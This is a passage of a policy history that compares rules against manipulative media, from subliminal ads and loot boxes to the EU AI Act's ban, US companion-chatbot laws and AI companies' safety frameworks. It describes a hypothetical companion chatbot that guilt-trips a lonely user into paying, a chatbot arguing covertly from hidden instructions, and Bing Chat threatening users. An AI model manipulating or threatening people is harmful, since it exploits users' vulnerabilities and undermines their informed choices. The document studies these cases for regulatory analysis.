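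Disclosure, which Vicary also offered in 1958, is a suitable remedy for hidden messages but would do less to limit the influence of a persuasive chatbot. In the eight-week experiment with American voters, the chatbot that argued openly changed opinions far more than the one that argued covertly.

Other scholars thought the word "subliminal" was too narrow to protect anyone. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) starts from the usual scientific meaning, in which a stimulus is subliminal if it affects people who don't notice it. Such effects are weak and brief.

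On this reading, the ban would miss most of the influence that worries ethicists. Bermúdez and colleagues describe how the ride-hailing company Uber sent drivers messages such as "You are $6 away from making $40 in net earnings" to discourage them from going home. Drivers can read the message but may not realise that the target is arbitrary, or that Uber chose it to make stopping feel like a loss. Bermúdez and colleagues wanted a definition that covered cases like this without burdening every company whose software affects people's choices. Huawei, a technology company with an interest in avoiding that burden, funded the work.

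The Commission defines "subliminal" broadly. Under its guidelines, a technique is subliminal if the person is unaware of the influence, how it works or its effects on their decisions and opinions. By that definition, the chatbot with hidden instructions to argue about basic income used a subliminal technique, although its users could read everything it wrote.

Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2023), in *Regulating AI*, found no concrete evidence that any AI system had manipulated people with subliminal techniques. Some researchers wanted to remove the term, but Zhong and colleagues would keep it. They argue that an AI system might learn each user's perceptual threshold and test hidden cues on millions of people until some worked. This possibility is speculative, and better targeting would not by itself make a very brief effect last longer.

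Their objection to the word "purposefully" is stronger. They warned that a developer could claim nobody had meant the system to manipulate anyone, and proposed wording that would also cover unintended manipulation. Lawmakers kept "purposefully", but the Commission reads it loosely enough for the ban to cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or because human reviewers gave them better ratings. The EU's Court of Justice could still read the word more strictly.

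### Applying the ban to a companion chatbot

Suppose a lonely adult has talked to a companion chatbot every evening for six months. The chatbot starts saying that it feels neglected, and warns that it will forget their time together unless the user buys a subscription for €300 a year. The user buys it. The ban's first condition, that someone has placed an AI system on the market, is clearly met, but the others are harder to establish.

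**The technique.** The user reads the plea and knows that the chatbot wants a purchase, so the authority would probably call the technique manipulative or deceptive rather than subliminal. Under the guidelines, manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's situation. Loneliness qualifies here, but not under the separate ban in Article 5(1)(b), which protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. The chatbot's claim to feel neglected may also be deceptive.

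This is the easiest condition to prove, because the conversations are in writing. But one transcript would not be enough, because the European Commission excludes incidental manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions, and a chatbot words its replies differently every time. An authority would need thousands of conversations to show a pattern, and the company holds them.

To count as distorting behaviour, the plea must "appreciably" impair the user's ability to make an informed decision. Authorities normally ask how it would affect an average member of the targeted group, but they can consider the effect on a particular individual if the system tailors its messages. The company would reply that the user knew the price and knew the chatbot was software. Lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions if it is open about its aims and gives accurate information.

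No experiment on AI persuasion measures this impairment. Researchers measure how far opinions move, or how many people donate or sign a petition. Someone convinced by accurate facts and someone who gave in to guilt can move the same distance on a 100-point scale, so an authority could show that a chatbot was very persuasive without having any evidence that it impaired anyone's judgement.

The company's aim may be easier to prove. If the chatbot's instructions were to exploit lonely users, the authority could use them as evidence of an objective to distort behaviour. The FCC could rely on intention alone under its 1974 policy on subliminal messages, but an EU authority would still have to establish the remaining conditions.

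**A decision not otherwise taken.** The user might have subscribed anyway. To measure the plea's effect, somebody would have to send it to some users and a plain price notice to others, chosen at random. Suppose each group has 100,000 people, and 6,000 subscribe after the plea and 4,000 after the notice. The plea then produced about 2,000 extra sales. If it put nobody off subscribing, it caused one in three of the sales in its group, but nobody could tell which ones.

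A trial with about 1,900 people in each group would usually detect a difference of that size. Online companies routinely run such comparisons, so they may already have the evidence. An outside researcher would need a company's help to run the trial, and a regulator would have to know what evidence to request.

Whether harm is significant can depend on the victim, since a loss of €300 may be trivial for one person and serious for another. The Commission lists severity, scale, duration, reversibility and the victim's vulnerability as factors, but it also wants the effect on individuals to be material and significant in each case. If a million users each lost €30 to the same trick, the company would gain €30 million but might cause no significant harm in this sense.

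Emotional dependence might count as psychological harm. The guidelines give the example of a companion app that makes users dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. They cite a 2024 taxonomy of harmful chatbot behaviours, which does not estimate how often those behaviours occur. The guidelines also describe a companion whose human-like features make it more engaging, which is lawful because it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. The two apps might look much the same to a user. An authority would have to show that the harm was likely, and experiments on companion chatbots are too few and too short to help much.

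The Future of Privacy Forum counts the causal link as a fifth condition, which the Commission's guidelines analyse separately from the four they list. The Act already required this link by banning techniques that distort behaviour, "thereby causing" a decision that leads to harm. The Commission added the standard of proof, which is a "plausible" link between the technique and the behaviour, and between the behaviour and the harm. The harm need not have happened yet.

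That standard is much lower than the one the parents in the Judas Priest case had to meet, but plausibility must still rest on scientific knowledge and on information about how the system affects people in real life. Transcripts are a weak substitute for that information. In 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind reported experiments with about 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. How often a model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how much it influenced them. The company could also blame causes outside the chatbot, such as a bereavement. The ban excludes such causes if the company could not reasonably have foreseen them.

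If the user were 15, an authority could use Article 5(1)(b), which can apply even if the user's ability to make an informed decision is not impaired. The Commission also recommends a precautionary approach for vulnerable groups when the harm is uncertain, though significant harm would still have to be likely. One of its examples is a game that uses AI to give children personalised, unpredictable rewards that encourage compulsive play. Such rewards resemble loot boxes, whether or not the child pays.

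Consumer law is the better tool for protecting adults. Under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, officials need to show only that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision to buy. They don't have to show significant harm. A consumer agency could therefore pursue the €30 trick, and the proposed Digital Fairness Act would strengthen the rules on unfair practices online. The AI Act's ban also covers manipulation outside buying and selling, such as conversations that push people towards violence or self-harm. The Commission thinks authorities should interpret the ban narrowly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

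The ban still allows research that could improve the evidence. According to the law firm Covington, the Act does not apply to systems that scientists build solely to study how people respond to subliminal or deceptive stimuli. A European university could probably run the covert chatbot experiment legally under the Act, though it would still need ethical approval.

### Enforcement so far

No authority appears to have announced a decision or a fine under Article 5(1)(a) by early December 2026. This does not show whether companies complied during the first 18 months, because the enforcement system was not yet in place. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains that the ban took effect in February 2025 but that the rules for enforcing it would apply only from August 2, 2026.

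The Future of Privacy Forum says the ban became enforceable a year earlier, on August 2, 2025. The Act's provisions on fines did begin to apply then, but the procedures for investigating AI systems came a year later. Governments also had to name their authorities by August 2, 2025, and many missed that deadline. In March 2026 the Commission's list showed national contact points for only eight of the 27 member states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

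The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office gained its investigative powers on August 2. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems inside the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems. A companion app that a small firm built on another company's model would therefore usually go to a national authority, which may have few staff and no access to the model. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool for users and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who could supply internal documents that an outside investigator would struggle to find.

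The law requires the Commission to review the list of banned practices every year. In the first review, published in May 2026, most member states saw no need for changes, mainly because they had no practical experience to judge by. The Commission had discussed the list with them in May 2025, three months after the ban took effect. It also searched databases of AI incidents. By the standards this history applies to other rules, the verdict on Article 5(1)(a) is undecided because nobody has measured compliance or exposure.

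In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million under the EU's older data protection law. It found that Luka had handled personal data without a proper legal basis and had failed to check users' ages. Like the Belgian Gaming Commission with loot boxes, the authority did not have to prove that the product had harmed anyone.

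### Duties for the largest models

Some of the AI Act's duties on companies depend on the type of system and apply without evidence of harm. Since August 2, 2026, companies have had to tell chatbot users that they are dealing with AI and to label deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or audio that AI has generated or altered. A company has to prove only that it gave the notice.

The Act also requires makers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those that pose a "systemic risk", to assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code lists four risks that they must always assess: harmful manipulation, loss of control,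 cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Here the company has to supply the evidence. It must test the model, usually with help from outside evaluators, set measurable levels of risk in advance, and report its conclusions to the AI Office. This comes closer to reversing the burden of proof than any earlier rule on media influence, but the company only has to show that it looked for the risk and that what it found is acceptable by criteria it chose itself. It does not have to prove that the model is harmless. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate the model and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

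There is no agreed level at which persuasion becomes harmful manipulation. A company could treat the contest between AI models and human persuaders as a warning, because the leading models outperformed professional canvassers, or as reassurance, because most of the effect disappeared within months. The code largely leaves that judgment to the company, although the AI Office can challenge it.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show by other means that it meets them.

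### Companion chatbot laws in the United States

American states have regulated companion chatbots more directly, after parents alleged in lawsuits that chatbots had contributed to the suicides of their teenage children. The laws require the same precautions of every company that offers such a chatbot, whether or not the parents' claims are true.

New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025. Companies must remind users that they are not talking to a human. The reminder must appear at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. Companies must also have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law applies to any product that simulates a continuing human relationship, so the attorney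 general has to prove only that the reminder or the procedure was missing.

California's law, Senate Bill 243, has applied since January 1, 2026. Companies must tell users that a chatbot is AI only where a reasonable person might take it for a human. Every company must publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If a company knows that a user is under 18, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. A company that never checks ages may not "know" that a user is under 18. The "reasonable certainty" test in the Digital Fairness Act only partly removes this weakness.

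In California, people who suffer an injury because of a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but they have to show that the violation caused the injury, which New York's attorney general does not. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Few other rules in this history require companies to produce regular statistics, but these will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users are in distress or that a company has become better at noticing distress.

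Neither state restricts what a companion chatbot may sell. An early version of the Californian bill would have barred chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, the feature that makes loot boxes resemble slot machines, but legislators removed that provision. The reminders may also have little effect. Someone who talks to a chatbot for 40 minutes every evening would never see the three-hour notice, and people can become attached to something they know is a machine.

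Other states' laws come closer to covering the example of the €300 subscription. A 2025 Utah law requires mental health chatbots to clearly label any advertisement in their conversations and disclose who paid for it. Washington State's House Bill 2225, passed in 2026, takes effect in January 2027 and forbids companion chatbots to use manipulative techniques that prolong a minor's emotional attachment. The banned techniques include asking for gifts or purchases as though the relationship depended on them. An authority could prove this from transcripts alone, without a randomised trial or evidence of significant harm. The law does not extend this protection to adults, even if they are lonely.

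### What the companies promise

Some AI companies have written frameworks that commit them to testing new models for dangerous abilities and withholding or restricting those that cross a threshold. The two best-known frameworks moved in opposite directions on persuasion in 2025.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks. In August 2024 the company rated its GPT-4o model a medium risk for persuasion because some of its text was slightly more persuasive than human writing in tests. A high rating would have stopped OpenAI from releasing a model until it had reduced the risk. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework, which now covers only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds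 of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and by investigating influence operations.

The experiments partly support OpenAI's decision, because the effects of AI persuasion fade and nobody has shown that it has changed an election. But OpenAI's criteria would exclude almost any gradual influence on opinion, however widespread, since no single conversation does immediate or irreversible damage. Rules against misuse also depend on catching people who misuse a model after its release, and they would not stop OpenAI's own chatbot from becoming more persuasive.

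Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. The company designs the tests, decides whether a model has reached the threshold and chooses the response. It can also rewrite the framework at any time, as OpenAI did with its own.

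OpenAI's own framework no longer tracks harmful manipulation, but the company signed the EU's code of practice, so it has to assess that risk for its most advanced models and report the results to the AI Office.

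## What the cases share and where they differ

Governments and industries have made or tried to make many rules against harmful media influence since 1958. The table applies this history's four questions to the main ones.

| Rule and instrument | Evidence at the time | Burden of proof | Enforcement | Evaluation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US broadcasters' ban on subliminal messages, 1958 (industry rule) | One unverified claim | On nobody | Most stations cut hidden frames from a toy commercial in 1973 | None | Lapsed, 1983 |
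| British ban on subliminal broadcasts, 1964 (statute) | The same claim, by then discredited | On the regulator, to show use of the technique | Regulators' codes | None | Undecided |
| FCC policy on subliminal broadcasts, 1974 (licensing policy) | The same claim | On the FCC, to show intent to deceive | Letters, no penalty over "RATS" | None | Undecided |
| US limits on advertising to children, 1978 (proposed ban) | Good on young children's understanding, poor on teeth | On the FTC, to show unfairness | Never took effect | Staff report, 1981 | Lapsed |
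| Quebec's limits on advertising to under-13s, 1980 (ban) | An argument about fairness, with studies filed later in court | On the province, to show a reasonable basis | Many early charges, few later cases | Two independent studies | Held up on television, undecided elsewhere |
| California's limits on violent games, 2005 (ban on sales to minors) | Associations and small laboratory effects | On the state, under the strictest test | Courts blocked the law | None | Lapsed, 2011 |
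| British limits on unhealthy food advertising, 2007 (ban around children's programmes) | Reviews that found a modest effect | On Ofcom, to justify the cost | Almost complete compliance | One official and one independent study | Held up weakly |
| Chinese loot box rule, 2017 (disclosure of odds) | Little research on harm | On the authorities, to show missing odds | 95.6% compliance in top iPhone games | Independent study | Held up weakly |
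| Belgian action on loot boxes, 2018 (existing gambling law) | Little research on harm | On the regulator, to show that the legal definition fitted | Threats, little follow-up | Independent check: 82% of top games still had them | Misfired |
| Dutch action on loot boxes, 2018 (existing gambling law) | Little research on harm | The same | Order against EA | None | Lapsed, 2022 |
| British loot box principles, 2023 (industry rules) | Association with problem gambling, cause unproven | On those who wanted a law | None visible | Independent audit and official study | Misfired on disclosure |
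| South Korean loot box law, 2024 (disclosure of odds) | Experience with weaker industry rules | On the regulator, to show missing or false odds | Monitoring and correction orders | None yet | Undecided |
| EU ban on manipulative AI, 2025 (ban) | Hypothetical cases | On the authority, to show distortion and likely significant harm | No known decision | Annual review without compliance data | Undecided |
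| British 9pm limit on unhealthy food advertising, 2026 (time limit) | Laboratory studies of snacking | On the regulator, to show an identifiable product | Several rulings | Too early | Undecided |

Three of these rules held up at least partly, four lapsed and two misfired. The other five cannot be judged yet because nobody has the necessary measurements. The British statute and the FCC policy on subliminal messages would count as misfires if their purpose was to prevent mind control, but not if it was to stop broadcasters from deceiving viewers. Nobody knows how many hidden messages they prevented.

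### Cheap rules and correct rules

Having the facts right did little to help a rule get adopted or last. The FTC's staff were right that young children did not understand commercials, but their proposal failed. The rules against subliminal messages began with a false claim, and two of them are still in force at least 50 years later.

The cost to industry explains more about which rules survived. No industry sold subliminal advertising on any scale, so nobody campaigned to repeal the bans. The FTC's proposal threatened the income of broadcasters and several other industries, and it failed. EA went to court over its football packs and won. Britain's 9pm limit survived, but it started three years late and with an exemption for brand advertising. Games trade bodies are now resisting the Digital Fairness Act.

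Quebec is the main exception, since its ban cost broadcasters money and survived. The loss was about 1% of the province's advertising market, and companies could still advertise children's products to parents. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban by only three votes to two.

Belgium's ban lasted for a different reason. A company that can ignore a rule has little reason to spend money on getting it repealed, so a costly rule can stay in force because nobody enforces it. How long a rule has been in force is therefore a poor measure of its success.

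### Deception, definitions and harm

Regulators who could treat a practice as deceptive, or apply an existing legal definition to it, could act sooner than those who had to prove harm. The Belgian Gaming Commission took about five months to assess loot boxes under gambling law, while Britain took more than three years to get from a review of food advertising to its first restrictions. California, which had to prove that violent games harmed children, lost in court.

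But courts can reject a regulator's reading of a legal definition, and companies can ignore it. The Dutch regulator lost its case because judges decided that football packs were part of a larger game of skill. Research on harm would not have helped, because harm was not the legal question. The Belgian commission's reading survived its first court test, but most of the top iPhone games contained loot boxes despite it.

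Deception looks like the most durable legal basis, since the FCC policy and the British statute have lasted longest. But both concern subliminal messages, which also cost the least to ban, and we cannot tell from the table whether the legal basis or the low cost explains why the rules lasted. Quebec is a better test because its ban was costly and the court there accepted manipulation as a harm in itself. The FTC made a similar argument about unfairness in the same period but lost in Congress, where its opponents mattered more than the argument's legal merits. A good legal basis seems to protect a rule much better from judges than from legislators.

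### Licences, borders and baselines

Compliance was highest where the enforcer could shut a company out of the market. British broadcasters and Chinese game publishers need official approval. Almost all the broadcasters followed the rules on food advertising, and almost all the publishers followed the rules on disclosing loot box odds. British games companies faced no such threat under their voluntary principles. The Belgian commission could threaten prosecution but had little money to pursue companies abroad.

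Access to foreign media weakened the Swedish and Belgian rules. It weakened Quebec's less, because of the difference in language. Such access can also make a rule easier to evaluate. Goldberg's study depended on American television reaching some of Quebec's children.

None of the rules came with an evaluation good enough to settle whether it worked. Ofcom planned reviews of its food rules from the start, and the British government commissioned a study of the loot box principles, but neither had a sound baseline from before the rules. Much of what is known about Quebec and Belgium comes from outside researchers who acted on their own initiative. A survey in the months before a rule takes effect would provide a baseline and would cost little compared with most of the rules in the table.

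Someone also has to act on an evaluation. In Belgium the justice minister accepted Xiao's findings, and the commission came to think a ban was undesirable, but the law stayed the same.

### Hidden and open influence

Lawmakers have been quickest to ban influence that people cannot see, and the EU's ban on manipulative AI lists subliminal techniques first. But open influence is often stronger. A single open conversation with a chatbot had a far larger effect than either eight weeks of covert arguments or the hidden messages in the pooled advertising experiments, though the studies measured different things.

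Politics probably explains much of this. Hardly anybody will defend a hidden message in public, while open persuasion includes sermons, election campaigns and most of journalism. People can also argue back or leave when they know that somebody is trying to persuade them. That is a principled reason to ban hidden influence even when it is weak, but it does not make hidden influence the larger danger.

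The other episodes do not fit this pattern. Children could see the cereal commercials and players could see the loot boxes, so regulators were dealing with open influence on people who might misunderstand or be unable to resist it. Those rules also met the most opposition.

### When early action pays

A simple test puts evidence and cost together. Let *p* be the chance that the harm is real, *H* its size if it is real, *e* the share of it that the rule would prevent, and *C* the cost of the rule. Acting early pays when

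*p* × *H* × *e* > *C*

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a practice does €50 million of harm a year, and a rule would prevent half of it. The expected benefit is 0.2 × €50 million × 0.5, or €5 million a year, so the rule is worth having if it costs less than €5 million a year. Lawmakers can therefore be right to act even when they are fairly sure that a harm does not exist, provided the harm would be large and the rule is cheap.

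A ban on **subliminal advertising** was easy to justify. Suppose that in 1958 the possible harm was $10 million a year, a ban would have prevented 90% of it, and memos and checks cost $10,000. The ban would have been worth its cost if the chance of real harm was above about 1 in 900. Vicary's claim was weak, but a reasonable person could have thought harm more likely than that. Searching every broadcast frame by frame for $5 million a year would have been worth the cost only if the chance was above about 56%, and his claim was never strong enough to justify that estimate.

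The ease of passing is also a weakness. Almost any alarm can justify a rule that costs almost nothing, and some burdens do not appear in a broadcaster's accounts. A vague ban that made film-makers afraid to use a single-frame cut would have been a greater burden than the memos.

**The US children's proposal** does much worse because its *e* is low. An audience threshold of 20% would have reached mostly weekend morning programmes, which made up about 13% of young children's viewing. With *e* at 0.13 and *p* at 0.9 for the claim that young children misunderstood commercials, the harm had to be about 8.5 times the cost of the rule to justify it. For tooth decay, with *p* at perhaps 0.3, the harm had to be almost 26 times the cost. If commercials made for children clustered on those mornings, so that the rule would have reached 40% of them, the 8.5 falls to 2.8.

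The formula does not define what counts as *H*. Westen counted the deception itself, while Beales counted only injuries that parents could not prevent, so they could have agreed on every other number and still disagreed about the rule.

Belgium's ban is harder to judge because the companies that ignored it reduced its cost as well as its benefit. If full compliance would have prevented €10 million of expected harm a year at a cost of €6 million, compliance by a fifth of the market would prevent €2 million of harm at a cost of €1.2 million, and the benefit would still exceed the cost. But players who cannot buy loot boxes in one game can buy them in another. If half of the prevented harm simply moved to games that still sold them, the benefit would fall to €1 million, less than the cost.

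The heaviest spenders make it even harder to judge whether a loot box ban works. Xiao et al. cite a finding that 1% of spenders generated 26.3% of loot box revenue. If a ban cut that group's spending by only 20% and everyone else's by 90%, total spending would fall by 72%. The ban would look like a success, although the people with the most to lose would still be spending 80% as much as before.

The test treats the decision as final, which it seldom is. Suppose a rule costs 10 a year and prevents 15 a year of harm if the harm is real, and the chance of that is one half. The rule gains 5 a year in one case and loses 10 in the other, an average loss of 2.5. Over ten years the choices look like this:

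- A permanent rule loses 25 on average.
- Waiting a year for a study that settles the question, and then acting only if the harm is real, gains 22.5.
- Adopting the rule now and dropping it after a year if the study finds no harm gains 20.

Waiting is slightly better than a trial rule if the study will happen anyway. If the study cannot happen without the rule, the trial is clearly better because waiting gains nothing. Waiting also looks worse if a year of harm cannot be undone.

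Decisions to regulate and decisions not to have both proved hard to reverse. Belgium still has its ban, and the United States still has the 1980 law that stopped the FTC, though television, advertising and the research have all changed since. A government that decides to wait needs to make sure it can still act later.

### How much evidence to ask for

People who accept the formula can still disagree about how strong the evidence for *p* must be before a government acts. The venture capitalist Martin Casado wrote in 2024 that policymakers should keep existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risks, meaning the risks it adds to those of earlier computer systems. Casper and colleagues quote him as an example of setting the standard of evidence too high.

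They argue that the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Researchers study the most easily measured harms first, and many of them have received money from the companies concerned. Anyone who waits for this evidence to become conclusive will neglect some risks for a long time.

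Casper and colleagues would require different amounts of evidence for different kinds of rules. A substantive rule limits what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient, while a process rule governs how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. They accept that limited evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but see it as a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States one.

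The loot box record suggests that process rules can be cheap, but it gives less reason to expect good evidence from them. Disclosing odds cost little, yet most British companies did not do it, and Nexon misled Korean players about its odds. A process rule therefore needs someone to check what companies report.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes this checking central. It was written at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, partly because he wanted rules with an empirical basis. The report counts simulations, stress tests and comparisons with past cases as evidence, along with observed harm, on the reasoning that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. It recommends public disclosure, independent testing, whistleblower protection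 and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

These recommendations overlap heavily with the 15 measures, although the two groups began as opponents. In 2024 Bommasani and other researchers wrote that highly committal policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues called that article's milestones unworkably vague and complained that it did not disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. By mid-2025 both groups wanted rules that generate information, and they still disagreed mainly about how much proof a ban needs.

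Bommasani and colleagues also recommend judging AI by its marginal risk, which is tricky for persuasion because the result depends on what AI is compared with. Compared with elite debaters, the leading models' added effect on opinion is under 5 points. But few voters will ever talk privately with a champion debater, while hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots. For most of them, the realistic comparison is a leaflet, an advertisement or no contact at all.

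Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, begin with a London inquest. The coroner found that online content had contributed to the death of a 14-year-old girl, Molly Russell, while scientists were still debating whether such technologies cause harm. Orben and Matias want remedies tested earlier and public registries where people can report harm. According to the University of Cambridge, they also suggest that panels of affected people, or "science courts" of experts who make rapid assessments, could decide how much evidence is enough to start testing a remedy.

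Registries would help researchers notice a problem, but the reports would be weak evidence of its cause. A registry of subliminal harm would quickly have received many reports from the Canadian viewers who felt hungry or thirsty during the "Phone Now" test, even though the message had nothing to do with food or drink.

Expert panels may also disagree. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared three prominent American reports from 2023 and 2024 on social media and teenagers' mental health. The reports cited 617 academic articles between them, and less than 1% of the sources overlapped. The Surgeon General's office recommended limiting children's access, while the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warned against strict age limits.

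The Surgeon General's office and the National Academies might have disagreed even if they had read the same articles, because they put the burden of proof on different sides. The office said there was too little evidence to conclude that the platforms were safe, and the Academies said the research did not support the conclusion that the platforms harmed teenagers in general. Both statements can be true. Haidt and Rausch (2026) openly put the burden on showing safety. They ask whether social media is "reasonably safe" for children, as one would of a toy, and answer that it is not. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski reply in effect that policies based on overstated evidence can also do harm and reduce the public's trust in scientists.

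The choice of threshold also matters less if one side supplies most of the evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on American AI policy, discusses the risk of information capture, in which regulated companies control decisions by submitting so much complex material. Capture is not inevitable. The FTC's staff received a mass of comments on children's advertising and still concluded that young children could not evaluate commercials. But few regulators have the staff to read that much.

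### The limits of a few chosen cases

Setting a threshold would be easier if anybody knew how often early alarms turn out to be false. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 health and environmental cases that critics had described as needless regulation, and confirmed only four as false alarms: American measures against swine flu in 1976, and rules on saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. About a third of the 88 were real risks and another third were unsettled. In most of the rest, the authorities had never acted or the critics had defined the risk too narrowly.

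The four false alarms that Hansen and Tickner found among 88 cases don't give the error rate of early regulation, because they counted an alarm as false only when scientists had at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. Every unsettled case therefore counted in the regulators' favour. Among the settled cases, four were false and about 29 were real, which is roughly one false alarm in eight. If all the unsettled cases also proved false, the share would be just over half. None of the cases they describe concerns media influence, where it is especially hard to establish that there is no effect.

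The choice of cases can determine the lesson. An earlier volume in the same series covered only cases where warnings were missed, and its editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution but got none they could use. Bommasani and colleagues chose tobacco, fossil fuels and the insecure early internet, where earlier action would have helped. They add shorter examples of successful rules, such as seat belts, and warn that history never repeats itself exactly. Someone who chose subliminal advertising, comic books and Belgian loot boxes would be much more cautious about acting early.

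The table has similar problems, and it leaves out alarms that faded without a rule. Several rules are not independent, since the Belgian and Dutch regulators acted on the same games in the same year and EU lawmakers took "subliminal" from broadcasting law. Researchers may also be more likely to check a rule they suspect of failing, which would make failure look more common than it is. With 14 rules and at least five possible explanations, a single reversed court judgment could change the pattern.

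Earlier forms of influence also changed slowly enough for researchers to keep up. Xiao could check Belgium's 2018 ban in 2022 because loot boxes still worked in much the same way. But a change in later training was enough to make a newer version of GPT-4o more persuasive than the old one. A four-year evaluation of a chatbot rule would describe products that companies had long since replaced.
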